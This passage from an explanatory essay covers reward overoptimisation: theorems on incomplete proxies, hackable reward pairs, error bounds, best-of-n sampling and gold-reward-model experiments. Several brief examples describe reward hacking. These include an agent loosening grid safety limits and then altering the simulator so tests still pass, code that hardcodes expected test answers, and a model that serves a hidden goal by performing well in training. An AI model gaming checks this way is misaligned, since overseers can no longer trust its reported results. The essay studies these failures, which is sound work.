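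Their first theorem is that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state. If one were higher, the optimiser could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy counts, and get a higher proxy reward, so the state would not be final. Omitted attributes take up resources without adding to the proxy reward, so this happens even if the optimiser was not designed to reduce them.

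For example, suppose a budget of 10 units is split between two goods in amounts a and b, so a + b = 10. True reward is ln a + ln b, the proxy is a alone, and the starting point is a = 2.

| a (the proxy) | b | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

Moving a small amount of spending from b to a adds 1/a to true reward per unit moved and subtracts 1/b. At the start the gain is 0.5 and the loss is 0.125, so raising the proxy also raises true reward. True reward peaks at a = 5, where the gain and the loss are equal. It is back to its starting level at a = 8 and then keeps falling without limit, even though the proxy can never rise above 10.

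The proxy worked at first because a was scarce and b was plentiful, but optimising it made a plentiful and b scarce. If a developer starts at a = 7 with the same proxy, true reward falls from the first step. More generally, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small increases in the proxy raise true reward if the proxy counts the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources and the optimiser doesn't waste resources.

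Their example of a real system is a recommender that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True reward is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, since diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. As the recommender optimises this proxy, true reward rises, levels off and then falls below its starting level. The same happens when any other pair of attributes is used as the proxy. The loss is limited here, though. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement quality, it is highest when each is about 7.1 and the other two attributes are zero. True reward is then 14.1 out of a possible 20.

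### What the result depends on

The second theorem gives the exact condition for unlimited loss: for every level of true reward, the set of states that reach at least that level within the resource limit, ignoring the floors, must be compact (closed and bounded). If this holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually takes true reward below any chosen level, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. If it doesn't hold, there is no such guarantee. Roughly, the condition means that going far enough in any direction either breaks the resource limit or makes the world worse than the chosen level. The budget example satisfies it if the goods are measured by their logarithms, which have no floor.

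Diminishing returns are the usual reason the condition holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it holds if true reward and cost are both sums over the attributes, each attribute's value per unit of cost falls towards zero without ever rising as the attribute grows, and marginal costs stay above some positive minimum.

Changing the budget example shows what happens without each ingredient:

- **No shared resources.** If a and b have separate budgets of 5 each, maximising a takes nothing from b. True reward rises until a reaches 5 and then stays level.
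- **Constant returns.** If true reward is 2a + b, it rises steadily from 12 at a = 2 to 20 at a = 10. If it is a + 2b, it falls steadily from 18 to 10. With the whole budget already in use, neither version has a peak.
- **Increasing returns.** If true reward is a² + b, it goes from 12 at a = 2 to 30 at a = 5 and 82 at a = 9. The more the optimiser neglects b, the less the neglect matters.
- **A high floor.** If b cannot fall below 3, optimisation stops at a = 7 with a true reward of 3.04. This is below the peak but above the start.

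A comment on Armstrong's post supplied the case of increasing returns, which is the reversal he asked about. The commenter illustrated it with a game that has a beginner's strategy and an expert's strategy. A player who practises only the expert's strategy loses little by neglecting the beginner's. Armstrong's example was a proxy that rewards helping whoever is worst off, when the true reward is average welfare. Another commenter doubted this example, expecting average welfare to fall as the priority given to the worst off rose from 90 per cent to 100 per cent.

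The answer to Armstrong is that people value many things, with diminishing returns to each, and that those things compete for resources. This is an empirical claim about human values, as he said it would have to be. It is reasonable for most of what people want from an economy or a public service, but specialising in a narrow task, such as multiplying matrices quickly, may sacrifice nothing that anyone cares about.

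### When the outcome is worse than the starting point

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that the compactness condition is too weak in one respect, because a floor can stop the decline in true reward before it does any net harm. He gives an example, similar to the budget, in which the condition holds but true reward starts at 4 and ends at about 4.25.

He also finds the compactness condition too strong, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. In the budget example, if we replace true reward with ab/(1 + ab), which always lies between 0 and 1, the ranking of allocations stays the same, so the peak is still at a = 5 and the break-even point at a = 8. But true reward now falls towards 0 instead of falling without limit, so the condition no longer holds. A condition for harmful optimisation should not depend on such a change of scale.

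Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance holds if every best feasible state has at least one omitted attribute above its floor. Maximising the proxy then cannot lead to the best state. Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is currently above its floor and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the current state. Maximising the proxy then leaves people worse off than doing nothing would. The budget example satisfies Minimal Balance but not Actual Balance when the floor for b is 3. If the floor is 1, it satisfies both, because true reward falls from 2.77 to 2.20.

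Actual Balance is the more useful condition for a developer, because it compares the end point of optimisation with the status quo and needs only a ranking of states. Neth thinks it plausible because the world is already somewhat well-rounded. For example, a university department that publishes many papers also produces some significant ones, and no number of insignificant papers would make up for losing those. Because the condition concerns only the end point, it doesn't establish how much optimisation pressure it takes to get there, and true reward might fall from the start.

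### Hackable pairs of rewards

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the proxy omits something valuable. Skalse and colleagues ask whether any kind of imperfect proxy could be unhackable. They call a pair of rewards hackable if there are two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. The robot can raise this proxy reward only by cleaning more of the first two rooms, and even if it stops cleaning the kitchen to do so, the true reward doesn't fall. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic, with a true reward of 1, above cleaning the other two rooms, with a true reward of 2.

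A proxy that ignores differences in value can also be safe or unsafe. Suppose the kitchen's true value is 2, the attic and bedroom are worth 2.5 together (1 for one and 1.5 for the other), and the proxy gives 1 for each room. The true reward and the proxy are then an unhackable pair. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the pair becomes hackable, because the proxy still ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone.

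All of this assumes that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can act at random, even the proxy that omits only the kitchen becomes hackable. Cleaning just the kitchen earns 0 from the proxy and has a true reward of 1. Cleaning just the attic with a probability of one in ten earns an average of 0.1 from the proxy and has an average true reward of 0.1. The second policy therefore scores higher on the proxy, although its true reward is ten times lower.

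Skalse and colleagues proved that the same is true of almost every proxy when policies can act at random. Apart from constant rewards, the only exceptions are pairs that rank all policies identically. The proof uses a policy's visit counts, which are the expected number of times it takes each action in each state, with later times counting less. The average return is the sum of each reward multiplied by its visit count, so each reward corresponds to a direction in the space of visit counts, and moving in that direction raises the return. If two rewards have different directions, some small step raises the return for one and lowers it for the other, and such a step is always available when policies can vary continuously. Restricting the robot to policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy, or nearly deterministic, does not help, because these sets also leave room for small steps.

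A finite list of policies has gaps between its members, so a designer can gradually change the direction of the true reward until two policies that used to differ become tied, and stop before any pair changes order. The resulting proxy ignores one distinction but reverses none. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line. If they do, two rewards that both vary along the line must rank the policies in either the same order or opposite orders. The paper also proves that similar reversals are essentially unavoidable for an agent that has the correct reward but plans with an imperfect model of its environment. For such an agent, even a finite list of policies does not guarantee that reversals can be avoided.

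The theorem shows that a decline is possible for almost any proxy, but it gives no reason to think one is likely. A reversal counts however small it is, and even if training would never reach either policy. It also counts when the proxy merely leaves out something valuable. Skalse and colleagues note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters that its proxy wouldn't reward that. They call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem doesn't answer Armstrong either, because U and V′ are also a hackable pair unless they rank all policies in the same order.

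### Moving along the faces of a polytope

When a decline is likely depends on the path that optimisation takes. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trace this path in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, using the same visit counts. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, the achievable visit counts form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and sharp corners, usually in many dimensions. Each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. Optimising the proxy means finding the point of the polytope furthest in the proxy's direction.

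Karwowski and colleagues consider steepest ascent, which always moves in the available direction that raises the proxy fastest. They expect ordinary training to follow a roughly similar path. From a point inside the polytope, steepest ascent goes straight in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, true reward rises along this first stretch. When the path hits a face, it turns to follow the face in a direction that still raises the proxy. This direction may lower true reward.

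The budget example becomes two-dimensional if some of the money starts out unspent. The affordable combinations of a and b form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10). Suppose the proxy is a, true reward is a + 2b, and the optimiser starts at a = 2, b = 2, where true reward is 6. It first spends the remaining money on a and reaches a = 8, b = 2, where true reward is 12. All the money is now spent, so any further increase in a has to come out of b. The optimiser then moves along the sloping edge of the triangle to a = 10, b = 0, and true reward falls to 10.

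True reward has constant returns in this example, yet it rises and then falls because a limit that had no effect at first begins to bind. This matters for reinforcement learning because average return there is always a plain sum over visit counts, so it cannot have diminishing returns in that sense.

True reward falls along a face only if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is larger than the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to the face. In the triangle these angles are 63 and 45 degrees. If true reward were 2a + b instead, its angle from the proxy would be only 27 degrees, and it would keep rising along the edge, from 18 to 20. In a polytope with many faces, the path turns many times. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gained per unit of distance never increases along the path, so the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular never grows from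 one face to the next. They conclude that a decline becomes more likely as optimisation pressure increases.

### How often true reward declined, and a rule for stopping

Karwowski and colleagues tested this account in small artificial environments, including grids, grids with a cliff to avoid, branching trees and environments with random transitions between up to 512 states. For each environment they drew two random rewards, used one as the true reward, and made a series of proxies by blending it with the other in different proportions. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure.

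True reward peaked and then declined in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. The declines were mostly small. In follow-up runs that varied one feature of a random environment at a time, the average drop was no more than about 3 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible true reward. When the proxy was further from the true reward, the peak came earlier and the drop was larger, but the angle between the two rewards explained only about 8 per cent of the variation in drop size. Agents that gave more weight to later rewards had slightly larger drops. The number of states made no clear difference.

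The figure of 19.3 per cent shows that declines are neither rare nor universal when rewards are random. It isn't an estimate for real systems, because their designers don't choose proxies at random and their environments are far larger. It also includes any fall from the peak, even if true reward stayed above its starting level. That level was set by a policy that acted at random, a much lower baseline than a trained language model.

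The geometry also leads to a rule for stopping early. Suppose a developer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. If the path has turned so far from the proxy's direction that another θ would take it past 90 degrees, some true reward consistent with the developer's knowledge is about to fall. This happens when the proxy gained per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its maximum possible rate. For θ = 30 degrees, the developer should stop when the rate falls below half. (The published pseudocode seems to have the inequality reversed, but the theorem has it the right way round.)

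In the triangle, proxy reward rises along the sloping edge at 71 per cent of its maximum rate. This is below sin 63°, or 89 per cent, so a developer who knows only that the angle between the proxy and true reward is at most 63 degrees must stop on reaching the edge. If true reward is a + 2b, it peaks at that point. If true reward is 2a + b, stopping there leaves it at 18 when it could have risen to 20.

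In the experiments the rule prevented every decline, but it yielded less true reward on average than optimising the proxy fully. The average loss was about 10 per cent in the random environments, 20 per cent in the trees, 30 per cent in the plain grids and 44 per cent in the cliff grids. Losses varied widely, and the median in the random environments was only about 0.1 per cent. Even among runs where full optimisation caused a decline, the fitted trend suggests that stopping early gave more true reward only when the drop would have exceeded about a fifth of the possible range. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the rule when avoiding a decline is essential. The rule also requires an upper limit on θ, and if the developer sets that limit too low, the decline can be as bad as with no rule.

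## Theory of error: when a small mistake in the reward causes a large mistake in behaviour

Karwowski and colleagues measured the distance between the proxy and the true reward as an angle. Developers more often measure the size of the error, and it matters a great deal whether they mean the largest error or the average.

### If the error is small everywhere

Suppose the proxy reward is never wrong by more than e, whatever the state and whatever the agent does in it. Let g be the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. For any given policy, the return calculated from the proxy then differs from the true return by at most

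e + ge + g²e + … = e / (1 − g).

Suppose the proxy reward is wrong by at most e at each step, and the discount factor is g. A policy's proxy return then differs from its true return by at most e/(1 − g). At worst, the proxy return is too low by this amount for the truly best policy and too high by the same amount for the proxy-optimal policy. The proxy-optimal policy has at least as high a proxy return, so its true return can fall short of the best by at most 2e/(1 − g). *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives the same doubling for agents that may also be wrong about how their environment works.

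If the proxy is off by at most e = 0.01 at each step, the discount factor is g = 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100 and the loss is at most 2. With a longer horizon, both figures grow in proportion, so the loss is still at most 2% of the highest possible return. The loss can reach this limit. Suppose one action always has a true reward of 0.51 and another 0.49, and the proxy gives both 0.50. An agent that always picks the worse action loses 0.02 at every step, for a discounted total of 2.

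That agent takes the wrong action every time but loses very little, so the bound limits the harm and not the change in behaviour. Gans's three-response example is consistent with the bound, even though changing the exploit's proxy reward by 0.03 moved the final true reward from 0.90 to 0.40. The small change switched the outcome from one response to another, but the loss was large because the proxy was already far from the true reward. Adding 0.02 to every proxy score leaves the choice unchanged and makes the largest error as small as a constant shift can make it, yet the proxy still misjudges both the good response and the exploit by 0.26. For a single choice, the bound is twice that error, or 0.52, and the actual loss is 0.50.

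A loss of "2 out of 100" can also seem safer than it is. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a simple case in which a reward that slightly confuses people's goals with the means to those goals leads to severe misalignment. A delivery robot shows how this can happen within the bound. Each delivery has a true reward of 1 and takes 200 steps, the first 50 of them on the charger. The proxy adds 0.01 for every step on the charger, since a charged battery is useful. With g = 0.99, making deliveries for ever has a true return of about 0.16 and a proxy return of 0.61. Sitting on the charger for ever has a higher proxy return, 1.0, but a true return of zero. The error never exceeds 0.01, and the loss of about 0.16 is far below the permitted 2, but it is all the true return the robot could have earned. A small e is reassuring only if it is small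 compared with the true reward available per step, which here averages 0.005.

Mistakes about what will happen next are more damaging than mistakes of the same size about reward. Lobel and Parr's worst case is a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. If an agent wrongly believes that each step carries a 0.5 per cent risk of moving to a permanently worthless state, it values the good state at 67 instead of 100. An error of 0.01 in the reward would change the value by only 1.

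Many training algorithms also estimate the value of a state, meaning the return the agent can expect from there. *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) showed that small errors in these estimates cannot produce arbitrarily bad performance. In practice the guarantee is weak. A set of lecture notes, *Upper bounds on policy loss*, gives the limit as 2g/(1 − g) times the largest error in value. For g = 0.99 that is 198 times the error, so if values are on a scale of 100, an error of 1 permits a loss larger than the whole scale, and the limit guarantees nothing. A mistaken value can make the agent lose a little reward at every step for as long as the agent keeps acting on it.

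### If the error is small only on average

Developers can't check a reward model in every possible state, so they test it on a sample and report the average error. That average can be low even when the error in rare states is enormous.

Suppose a cleaning robot's reward model scores the image from its camera. The model is exactly right except in one state in a million, where the lens is pressed against a white wall and the model gives a score of 1 although the true reward is 0. Cleaning earns 0.9 per step. The average error is one millionth, far smaller than the 0.01 in the earlier examples. But a robot that maximises the proxy drives to the wall and stays there, so its true return is close to 0 when it could have been close to 90. The uniform bound still holds, but it is too loose to be useful because it depends on the largest error, which is 1.

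The danger depends on how the system searches. Best-of-64 sampling from a policy that visited each state equally often would come across the wall in about 64 of every million attempts. A robot that can plan can reach the wall as long as it knows the way. A robot slightly too weak to find the way will behave well until it becomes capable enough, and then its true reward may drop suddenly.

The average also depends on whose behaviour supplied the test data. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, point out that researchers had mostly judged a learned reward by the policy trained alongside it. This can miss rewards that fail when used to train a new policy from scratch, because the new policy makes different mistakes during training and may visit states that the original never reached.

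Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out what a low average error does guarantee for a language model. They measure the error as the average squared difference between proxy and true reward over the reference policy's responses. They also need a measure of how far a better policy is from the reference policy, which they call coverage:

C = the average, over the better policy's responses, of π(y) / π₀(y).

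Here π is the better policy and π₀ is again the reference policy. If the better policy keeps only the best 1 per cent of the reference policy's responses, C is 100.

Huang and colleagues prove that for any method of choosing responses there are cases in which it falls short of the better policy by at least ¼ × √(C × average squared error). Suppose the typical error, the square root of that average, is 0.01. The guaranteed worst case is then a loss of at least 0.025 against a policy that keeps the top 1 per cent and at least 0.25 against one that keeps the top 0.01 per cent. More computation doesn't help, because the proxy simply doesn't contain the missing information. Huang and colleagues also give a method whose loss never exceeds a constant multiple of the same square root. So a low test error does guarantee good performance compared with policies near the reference policy, and the guarantee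 weakens steadily with distance. (This loss is regret, a shortfall from a better policy. A system can have high regret and still do better than the reference policy.)

Best-of-n sampling can make any response at most n times as common, because a response with probability p turns up among n samples with a probability of at most np. It can therefore multiply the average squared error by at most n, and the typical error by at most √n. If the typical error is 0.01 on ordinary responses, it is at most 0.08 for n = 64 but could reach 1 for n = 10,000. Huang and colleagues show that, apart from logarithmic factors, the loss can grow this fast. If n is too small, however, the samples may not include a good response. Even with the best choice of n, best-of-n can do worse than the best possible method. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a typical error of 0.001 can lead to a loss of about 0.01 with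 well-tuned best-of-n and 0.001 with the best possible method.

### What staying near the reference policy guarantees

Coverage and KL divergence both measure distance from the reference policy, but coverage is much more sensitive to a rare response becoming common. Suppose a flawed response has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy, and the optimised policy gives it 10 per cent of the time. The KL divergence is only 1.06 nats, about the same as for best-of-7, even though best-of-7 gives the flawed response at most seven times in a million. Coverage is about 10,000 for the optimised policy and 3.8 for best-of-7.

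The KL divergence is low because it depends on the logarithm of how much more common a response has become. Huang and colleagues note that an ordinary KL penalty can therefore fail to provide their guarantee, no matter how strong the penalty is. They instead use a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which equals half of C − 1 and so rises steeply when a rare response becomes common.

A KL limit gives some protection. If true reward lies between 0 and 1, a divergence of D nats cannot lower its average by more than √(D/2), by Pinsker's inequality. At 0.02 nats the average can fall by at most 0.1. At 2 nats the bound is 1, the whole range, and developers routinely go beyond 2 nats. The result of Kwa and colleagues about KL penalties requires errors of unlimited size. With bounded errors the proxy can't rise without limit, but true reward can still fall seriously at a moderate KL divergence.

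Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to measuring the proxy's error by squared differences. Doubling every proxy reward changes the squared error but not which response best-of-n selects. And when people only compare responses, it isn't clear that a true numerical reward exists beyond the ordering. Sriraman and Block instead measure error by how often the proxy and the true reward disagree about which of two typical responses is better. They judge a policy by its win rate, the share of comparisons in which its response beats one from the reference policy. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method can be, which may help explain why it does so well in practice.

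Best-of-n still fails when n is too large. Suppose the proxy ranks a one-in-a-million response first when it is actually the worst. The proxy and the true reward then disagree in only about two comparisons in a million, but as n grows, best-of-n will come to select that response almost every time. Sriraman and Block also show that a low rate of disagreement gives no guarantee about average true reward. A policy that is slightly better 99 times in 100 and ruinous once has a win rate of 99 per cent. Win rate may be the right way to judge a chatbot's prose, but it would be a poor way to judge a system whose rare failures do serious harm.

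### How much information a safe proxy needs

If a few bad errors can ruin a proxy, a designer might try to rule them all out in advance. In their 2026 paper comparing a fallen humanoid with a highly capable robot, Marklund and colleagues calculate how much information this would require.

They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between two baselines. The "contemporary value" is the best average true reward that a policy can achieve when its designer knows nothing about the environment or about what people want. The fallen humanoid performs at about this level. The "primordial value" is the best average true reward that a highly capable agent can achieve by maximising a reward function designed with the same lack of knowledge.

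One example is an AI agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it does nothing, the grid runs as it does now. Random changes would do little harm, since engineers would reject most of them. But an extremely capable agent rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests might loosen the limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. Designers could forbid this if they thought of it, but there are too many such possibilities to list.

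Their bound on the information that the proxy must contain about the true reward, in bits, is

bits ≥ (1/p) × [ T log₂(T/B) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − B)) ].

T is the catastrophe threshold. B is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward at that baseline. The attainability of an outcome is the probability that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The highest attainability of any outcome is p.

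One way to understand the formula is to think of the proxy as a ranked list of outcomes. The agent goes down the list until it reaches an outcome it can bring about. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent will pass over about a million entries first, so the designer must ensure that most of the top million outcomes are acceptable. The expression in square brackets is the information needed per entry.

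With T = 0.5 and B = 0.01, each entry needs 2.33 bits. If attainability is one in a million, the total is about 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photographs. Each comparison supplies at most one bit, so people would have to make at least about 2.3 million comparisons.

| Attainability p | Bits needed | Working years at one comparison a minute |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 2,300 | 0.02 |
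| One in a million | 2.3 million | 19 |
| One in a billion | 2.3 billion | 19,000 |
| One in a trillion | 2.3 trillion | 19 million |

A large company could easily afford the work at one in a million, though reaching the minimum wouldn't make the proxy safe. Nobody could afford it at one in a trillion, so the bound begins to matter somewhere around one in a billion, or later if the designer can also use written rules and ordinary text, which carry information about human values. The baseline B matters much less, since lowering it from 0.01 to one in a million raises the requirement per entry only from 2.3 to 9.0 bits.

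Attainability could easily be that low, because Marklund and colleagues define an outcome as a complete record of everything the agent will observe, and no agent can reliably bring about one exact record. But such a fine definition makes it hard to accept another assumption, that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. If they were, an agent told that a kitchen fire is bad would learn nothing about a bedroom fire, or even about the same kitchen fire a second later. In fact, the values people place on similar outcomes are related, and reward models would be useless if they weren't.

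Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer a partial answer. They sort the outcomes into groups and let the agent generalise perfectly within each group but not at all between groups. The same bound holds, but p is now the attainability of the most attainable group. They argue that p may hardly change, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

Whether the bound holds depends on that last step. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each attainable one time in a million. If all of them are attainable whenever one is, the group is also attainable only one time in a million, and the designer still needs 2.3 million bits. If they are attainable independently, at least one is attainable 63 per cent of the time, and the bound falls to under 4 bits. Real outcomes must lie between these extremes. For example, an agent can nearly always bring about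 some outcome in the vast group described by "the grid carries on much as before". A proxy that put this group first would need little information, but it would also accomplish little. The bound is more convincing for ambitious goals, where nobody can describe in advance a broad group of outcomes that is both acceptable and reliably attainable.

Their result about moderate capability needs a similar qualification. They model limited capability with a KL penalty, as in Gans's example, and assume that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. They then prove that, however few bits of information a proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy within that limit beats the contemporary value at some level of optimisation pressure. If the assumptions behind the information bound also hold, an unlimited optimiser of the same proxy ends in catastrophe, so moderate capability beats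 both extremes. But the proxy in the theorem is built for the proof, as a faint copy of the true reward plus random noise, so the theorem doesn't show that a designer's actual proxy has a useful range of optimisation pressure, how large the gain would be or where to stop.

The noise in that proxy is independent of the true reward. Independent errors could not push true reward below its starting level in the selection model discussed earlier, but in that model every draw from the reference policy had its own error, whereas here all policies that lead to the same outcome share one. Countless random policies leave the humanoid on the floor, so they all have the same error. Strange outcomes are far more numerous and each has its own error, so the highest proxy reward almost certainly belongs to one of them.

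### Is human value fragile?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made an informal version of this argument before the theorems were proved. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail. He thought that losing just one component of human values could make the future almost worthless. For example, a civilisation without boredom might replay a single perfect experience for ever, and one that placed no value on consciousness might flourish without any conscious beings to enjoy it.

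The AI researcher Katja Grace (2022) replies in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that small differences in values need not be disastrous. Yudkowsky's examples remove an entire component, which is a very particular way for values to differ slightly. People's values also differ from one another's, and if any small difference were disastrous, nobody could safely trust another person with great power either.

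Yudkowsky and Grace mean different things by a small error. Removing boredom from human values hardly changes the value of anything in ordinary life, because nobody can repeat a perfect experience for ever. The error is tiny when averaged over familiar situations, but it is about as large as possible for the endless repetition, like the cleaning robot's error at the white wall. If an AI system's values instead differed only slightly from human ones on every outcome, the uniform bound would apply and Grace would be right.

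The best answer to Grace is that training gives no reason to expect the errors to be harmless. It reduces the average error on the training data but does not control the error elsewhere. For example, when a reward omits some goods, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the error can stay hidden until an optimiser uses up the resources those goods depend on.

The best answer to Yudkowsky is that his conclusion also requires something to optimise the flawed values hard enough to reach the extreme outcomes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this point in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a reply to a more recent book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Carlsmith thinks their concern is serious, but argues that developers don't need to build systems with long-term goals that people would be happy to see optimised extremely hard. He is less worried than they are, particularly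 about systems of intermediate capability, which he sees as most directly the responsibility of human researchers to make safe. This answer depends on developers being able to keep such systems from optimising that hard, and competition may push developers to let them.

### Do trained models maximise reward?

The uniform bound and the information bound apply to an agent that maximises the proxy exactly. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training doesn't normally produce such an agent. In reinforcement learning, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, but this doesn't imply that the trained model will seek reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses the reward when it must choose between getting the reward and completing the task. He later limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient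 methods, which adjust a policy using the results of sampled behaviour and don't plan with a model of the environment.

Policy-gradient training can reinforce only responses the model has tried, which is a good reason not to apply worst-case theorems directly to trained models. If a flawed response has a probability of one in a million and training draws 100,000 samples, the response has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing at all. A proxy can therefore have a disastrous maximum that training never finds. This protection is weaker if responses partway towards the flawed one also score well, because training can then approach it gradually.

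But overoptimisation can happen even if reward isn't the model's goal. The exploit in Gans's example takes over because of its score, regardless of what happens inside the model, and best-of-n sampling doesn't train the model on the reward. In a later post, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner distinguishes pursuing the reward signal for its own sake from finding unintended ways to score highly, such as writing code that contains the expected test answers. Finding such ways is enough to produce a high proxy reward with a low true reward. A commenter on the post doubted that the distinction was natural, since some cases seem to fit both descriptions.

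A model's motives matter more once it meets situations that training didn't cover. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris argue that very different motives can all produce the behaviour that training favours. A model might pursue reward itself, follow a collection of habits tied to particular contexts, or have an almost arbitrary long-term goal that it serves by performing well in training. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers reward-seeking and several related goals natural possibilities because they are simple and need no extra reasoning about means and ends. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to Mallen and Shlegeris's post, adds that almost identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results after deployment. It also concedes that the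 behavioral selection model leaves out how an AI system's own reflection might change its motives.

If Turner is right and a model doesn't maximise its reward, a flaw in the reward may do no harm, but even a reward with no error may leave the model with motives that nobody intended. Marklund and colleagues recognise a similar gap in their own theory, which leaves open when a model is safe if it isn't explicitly optimising any objective. Developers often produce such a model by stopping training early and deploying it with fixed parameters.

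## Language-model experiments with a stand-in for human judgement

None of the theories so far predicts when a real language model's true reward will peak or how far it will then fall. To measure this, researchers need to know the true reward at every level of optimisation pressure, and people are too slow to score that many responses. Aouad and colleagues, for example, scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. At one response a minute, that would take a person almost nine years of full-time work. Gao and colleagues also point out that the effects are small, so a study with human raters would need many judgements at each level of optimisation pressure.

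Researchers therefore use a large "gold" reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. It labels the better response in each of many pairs, and they train a smaller proxy reward model on these labels. They then optimise a policy against the proxy alone and score the policy's outputs with both models.

### What a gold reward model leaves out

The method measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model. It does not measure any difference between the gold model and what people want, which Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of their work. They give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. OpenAI likewise sets aside the possibility that human preferences themselves fail to capture what matters.

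Using a gold model in place of human judgement could bias the measured decline in quality in either direction. Reward models tend to share flaws, so if the proxy and the gold model both overrate long answers, padding raises the gold score and the experiment understates the decline. But heavily optimised text is also unfamiliar to the gold model, so part of a fall in gold score could be due to the gold model's errors.

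One example from Gao and colleagues is a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, "A sponge" scored highest on the proxy, and its gold score, the experiment's standard of truth, was 0.48. Among 30,000 responses, a sentence about potholes scored highest on the proxy, and its gold score was higher, at 0.55.

### The founding experiment

Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following system, as their gold model. Their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, after they discarded two smaller ones that did little better than chance. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and kept back a tenth for testing. The policy, which usually had 1.2 billion parameters, had already been trained on human demonstrations.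 The researchers optimised it by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning, with no KL penalty except in one set of runs.

With both methods the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Two formulas fitted the gold scores well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, the gain in gold score is

- d(a − bd) for best-of-n sampling, and
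- d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues shifted the scores so that the reference policy's average score is zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1.

The best-of-n formula accurately predicted gold scores well beyond the data used to choose it. The researchers chose it from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support because they picked it from several candidates by comparing how well each fitted and extrapolated. It also can't be right near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement.

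Both formulas describe averages over many prompts. On a single prompt, the gold score can fluctuate. For the riddle, it dropped to −0.34 at n = 100, when the proxy scored the tornado answer highest, then recovered when the pothole answer took the top score.

### Where the curves peak

For best-of-n, the curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where its slope, a − 2bd, reaches zero and the gain is a²/(4b). The curve returns to its starting level at d = a/b, which is twice the distance of the peak and therefore four times its KL divergence.

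For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gain is a − b − b log d. The gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where it equals b × exp(a/b − 1). It returns to zero at the break-even point, d = exp(a/b), which is e times the distance at the peak, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

The next table uses a = 1 for both methods, with b = 0.2 for best-of-n and b = 0.4 for reinforcement learning. These values are illustrative and don't come from the experiment.

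| KL (nats) | n needed for best-of-n | Gain, best-of-n | Gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 150 | 1.20 | 1.45 |
| 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.58 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 1.16 | 1.71 |
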